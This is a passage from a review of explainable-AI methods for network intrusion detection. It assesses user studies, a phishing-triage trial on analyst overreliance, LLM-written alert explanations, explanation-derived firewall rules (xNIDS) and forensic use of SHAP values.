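| Why did the detector raise the alert? | From SHAP: mainly because the server received 90 connections in two seconds, when about 20 is normal. Nobody logged in, although 80% of normal records have a login. |
| What would have stopped it? | From the counterfactual: 30 connections instead of 90, with the same error rate and still no login. |
| Which machine sent the connections, and who runs it? | Missing |
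| Does it do this every day? | Missing |
| Did the same machine trigger other alerts, or log in somewhere later? | Missing |
| What should the team do now? | Missing |

The first answer requires the background averages as well as the shares, because an analyst can't tell from "+1.4 for c" what a normal count would be. The missing answers have to come from other sources, such as the list of company machines, older traffic and the server's logs. The detector may not receive the sender's address, since engineers often remove it to keep the detector from using it as a shortcut. In that case an explanation of the detector can't be used to identify the machine, and the alert screen has to look it up separately.

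### What practitioners say they want

Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners and asked whether four kinds of explanation would help them. Fifteen expected highlighted features to help, 14 a confidence score, 16 similar past examples, and 16 the object's history. Only three had ever used a tool that highlighted features, so most were judging that kind of explanation without having tried it.

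The interviewers' standard example may have made feature explanations look more useful than a SHAP plot. In it, a tool flags a file as malicious because the file contacts servers known to control malware. An analyst can act on that reason, but not on a SHAP value of +0.15 for SYN errors.

Ten of the 18 participants wanted explanations to help them check the model, and nine wanted them to help understand the attack. To understand the attack, individual participants wanted to know who was attacking, which addresses to block and how colleagues had handled similar alerts. Some worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Seven participants were managers and only two were security analysts, so people who triage alerts all day may want different things.

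*A user-centric approach to explainable AI in a security operation center environment* (Eriksson, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, came closer to the actual task. Eriksson built a neural network that raises network alarms, added LIME and SHAP explanations, and showed the results to ten interviewees alongside alarms from a signature-based system. According to the thesis, a good alarm makes clear what it is meant to detect, why that matters, and how certain the model is. After the interviews, Eriksson sketched a new table that sets the alarm's values beside those of regular traffic and shows the LIME and SHAP scores only as colours.

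The thesis concludes that LIME and SHAP add value and may shorten the analysis. The interviewees rated how much each system would shorten their work, but nobody timed them. Eriksson considered observing analysts at work but left it for later because the tool they would use didn't exist yet. Ayan and colleagues also used self-reports from their 15 participants, and plan to measure actual reliance. Kalakoti and colleagues asked analysts which features matter, but this doesn't show whether seeing those features improves a decision.

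### What experiments have measured

Few studies measure how well analysts perform with explanations. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says that little research has examined how trust signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate an alert.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this subject. Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts in each of three conditions. In the first they saw all the features, in the second they saw only those an AI assistant had selected, and in the third they could switch between the two views. Every condition included SHAP values.

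With the selected features, accuracy rose from 65% to 87% and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. When participants could switch between feature sets, accuracy fell back to 65%, though this condition always came last, so they may have been tired. The results suggest that showing fewer features is better, but they can't show whether SHAP helps, because nobody worked without it. Selecting features also changed the SHAP values, since each set of features had its own classifier.

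Each condition included one false positive. When shown all the features and their SHAP values, none of the 13 participants classified it correctly, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that SHAP will expose false alarms. With the selected features, seven did. Yet participants' average trust rating for the explanations was slightly higher with all the features, at 5.23 against 4.95. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to use trust as a substitute for accuracy.

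*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style.

| | Confidence display | Short prose | Counterfactual | Confidence display with optional prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
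| Workload (0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0 to 100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

Counterfactuals did well but took the most effort, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the last style. They also differed from the counterfactuals that a search over flow records produces. In a typical one, the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats. An analyst can check whether an address is on such a list, but would still have to interpret a change in the connection count.

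Rajhans's study also had no condition without an explanation. The last row, which Rajhans calls "trust calibration", comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation. Calibration would mean trusting the system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong, but Rajhans doesn't report how often the system's recommendations were wrong. Novices tended to accept the prose explanations uncritically.

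The best evidence on overreliance comes from a trial of email triage. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product. The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, each of which judged 25 emails that users had reported as suspicious. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts with short rationales, and a control group saw neither. To study errors, Bono gave some emails a false verdict with a plausible rationale.

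When the agent wrongly labeled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. When it wrongly labeled a harmless email malicious, the two groups had similar error rates (54% and 48%). The analysts therefore seem to have checked the agent's verdict less carefully when it labeled an email harmless than when it labeled one malicious.

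The reassurance also helped. Analysts who saw the verdicts accepted 86% of the correct "harmless" ones, while the control group judged only 65% of those emails harmless. If 95 of 100 "harmless" verdicts are right, as Bono told participants to expect, seeing them would prevent about 20 false alarms and cause between one and two more missed attacks. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed attack does.

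The trial can't isolate the effect of the rationales, because they always came with a verdict and the agent had also sorted the queue, while the control group saw the emails in random order. Still, the trial suggests that explanations that make traffic look harmless need more care than those that make it look dangerous.

A direct test of SHAP would give every analyst the same alerts and verdicts and vary only the explanation. One group would get no explanation, another the correct SHAP values, and a third the SHAP values from a different alert. If the last two groups performed equally well, the analysts would be responding to the presence of a chart rather than its contents. The test should include missed attacks and report them separately from false positives, since Bono's two kinds of error had very different effects.

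### Letting a language model write the explanation

A language model can turn a list of shares into readable sentences, but it can also add claims that the shares don't support. In *HiFi-XAI*, Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues (2026) give the ten leading features of an alert to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 automatically generated incident descriptions. Each description combined important features with the attack's name and an intent that the researchers had associated with that attack.

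In one printed example, from CIC-IDS2017, the model's text describes a "low-and-slow approach to covertly steal data". It names no feature or value that an analyst could check. The shares could support at most a statement such as "the flow's duration raised the score". The claims of theft and secrecy come from what the model learned to associate with such features. A second example gives "Denial-of-Service (DoS) or reconnaissance scan", two attacks that call for different responses.

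Awasthi and colleagues evaluated the text by comparing 100 outputs with explanations they had written. The average BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, was 0.99. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share, was 0.91. A text can score high on these measures and still contain a serious mistake. "The host sent many short connections to scan the server" and "The host sent many short connections to monitor the server" have a ROUGE-L of 0.90 because they share nine of ten words in order, although the first describes an attacker and the second describes the monitoring tool.

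The researchers drew the 100 test items at random from the same collection of about 50,000 descriptions as the training items. They don't mention keeping the two sets apart, and if they didn't, about 20 of the test items were also training items. No analyst used the text to make a decision.

The shares behind the text are also less sound than the paper suggests. Awasthi and colleagues say they fill in absent features conditionally to avoid impossible records, but their printed algorithm draws whole records from a model of the alert's neighbourhood and then overwrites the features that are present. The filled-in values depend on the present ones only through the choice of neighbourhood, so the algorithm can still produce records whose features contradict each other. The method is also slow on small devices, taking 125 seconds per explanation on a Raspberry Pi 4 for CIC-IDS2017.

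A safer design would have a program insert the numbers and use the language model only for wording. For the monitoring tool, the text could say that the server received 90 connections, that this raised the detector's score compared with normal traffic, and that the sender's identity is unknown. Claiming that somebody is scanning the server would require evidence from another source.

### Turning explanations into firewall rules

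Some researchers skip the analyst's reading and use the explanation to block traffic. Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *XNIDS*, do this for neural networks that judge each packet or flow in the light of earlier ones:

1. Find how much of the recent traffic the decision depends on, by lengthening or shortening the history while the detector's score stays almost the same.
2. Alter the inputs at random, with more weight on recent ones, and record the scores.
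3. Fit a linear model that can drop whole groups of related features, such as all the TCP fields, as well as single ones.
4. Choose whether the rule should cover one flow, one machine or several machines, by counting which addresses, ports and protocols dominate the traffic.
5. Write a rule with a target, an action, a priority and an expiry time, and translate it for the team's firewall.

Wei and colleagues tested xNIDS's explanations on four detectors. Removing the features that xNIDS ranked highest lowered detection accuracy faster than removing those chosen by SHAP or four other methods. Repeated runs of xNIDS shared 81% to 91% of their top features, compared with 47% to 56% for SHAP. Most explanations took less than 0.6 seconds, and writing a rule added about 0.025 seconds.

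They then measured how much traffic the rules blocked. The cautious setting, which blocks only single flows, stopped 74% of malicious traffic and 0.3% of harmless traffic. The middle setting stopped 96% of malicious traffic and 1.5% of harmless traffic. These rates come from recorded attacks. If they held for 10,000 connections, 1% of them attacks, the middle setting would block 96 malicious connections and about 145 harmless ones. After the researchers corrected several kinds of error, both settings blocked less than 0.04% of harmless traffic, or about four connections in this example.

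Wei and colleagues report that one of those corrections reduced errors by 100% for harmless traffic from infected machines. However, the detector raised 137,583 false positives both before and after the correction. Only the firewall's behaviour changed, from blocking 136,425 of these samples to blocking none. That protects users, but an analyst would still have the same number of alerts to read.

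The paper also has passages headed "network operators' understanding", in which the explanation of a scan or a flood matches the known attack. These passages give the researchers' own interpretations, not the results of a user study.

In *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2026) pay more attention to the analysts who read the explanations. Their system isolates the packets that probably caused an alert and translates the important features into terms that analysts use. It did better than xNIDS on measures that account for overlapping groups of features, and about equally well on sparsity, stability and accuracy after feature removal. None of these measures shows whether analysts make better or faster decisions.

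A rule based on the monitoring tool's alert could block the tool and leave the server unmonitored. xNIDS can prevent this with a list of services that its rules must never affect, but someone has to know the tool is harmless and add it to the list. Filter rules derived from counterfactuals also depend on someone knowing that the tool is harmless.

### SHAP values in a forensic report

In a forensic report, an investigator must state what happened and sometimes who intended it. SHAP values explain only the detector's output, so they can't establish what caused the traffic. They also can't show intent, because a monitoring tool's traffic and an attacker's scan can have the same SHAP values.

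*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges these limits, but its example sentence for a report goes beyond them. The sentence describes large data transfers and persistent connections, and calls the flow "a statistical anomaly consistent with exfiltrating behavior". The detector only separates attacks from harmless traffic, so it can't distinguish data theft from any other attack. The paper's table of interpretations also links one feature, bytes per second, to both data theft and the exhaustion of a server's resources.

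A high rate doesn't prove that a lot of data moved. The CIC-DDoS2019 attack record shown earlier had a rate of about 387 million bytes per second, but it contained only 1,162 bytes, sent in 3 microseconds. The table also lists duration as a sign of persistent connections in port scans, although the paper describes port scans as made up of extremely short flows. A large share for duration shows that the value affected the detector's output, but a reader has to check the record to find out whether the duration was long or short.

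An opposing expert could also choose a different background and reverse the sign of a feature's share, as happened with the monitoring tool's SYN errors. A report that doesn't name its background is therefore easier to challenge.

The investigator can safely report the recorded values, the detector's version and score, the background sample and the resulting shares, so that others can repeat the calculation. Claiming theft requires evidence such as the transferred files or the packet contents, and claiming intent requires evidence about the person who controlled the machine. The forensic method has not yet been tested with practising examiners.
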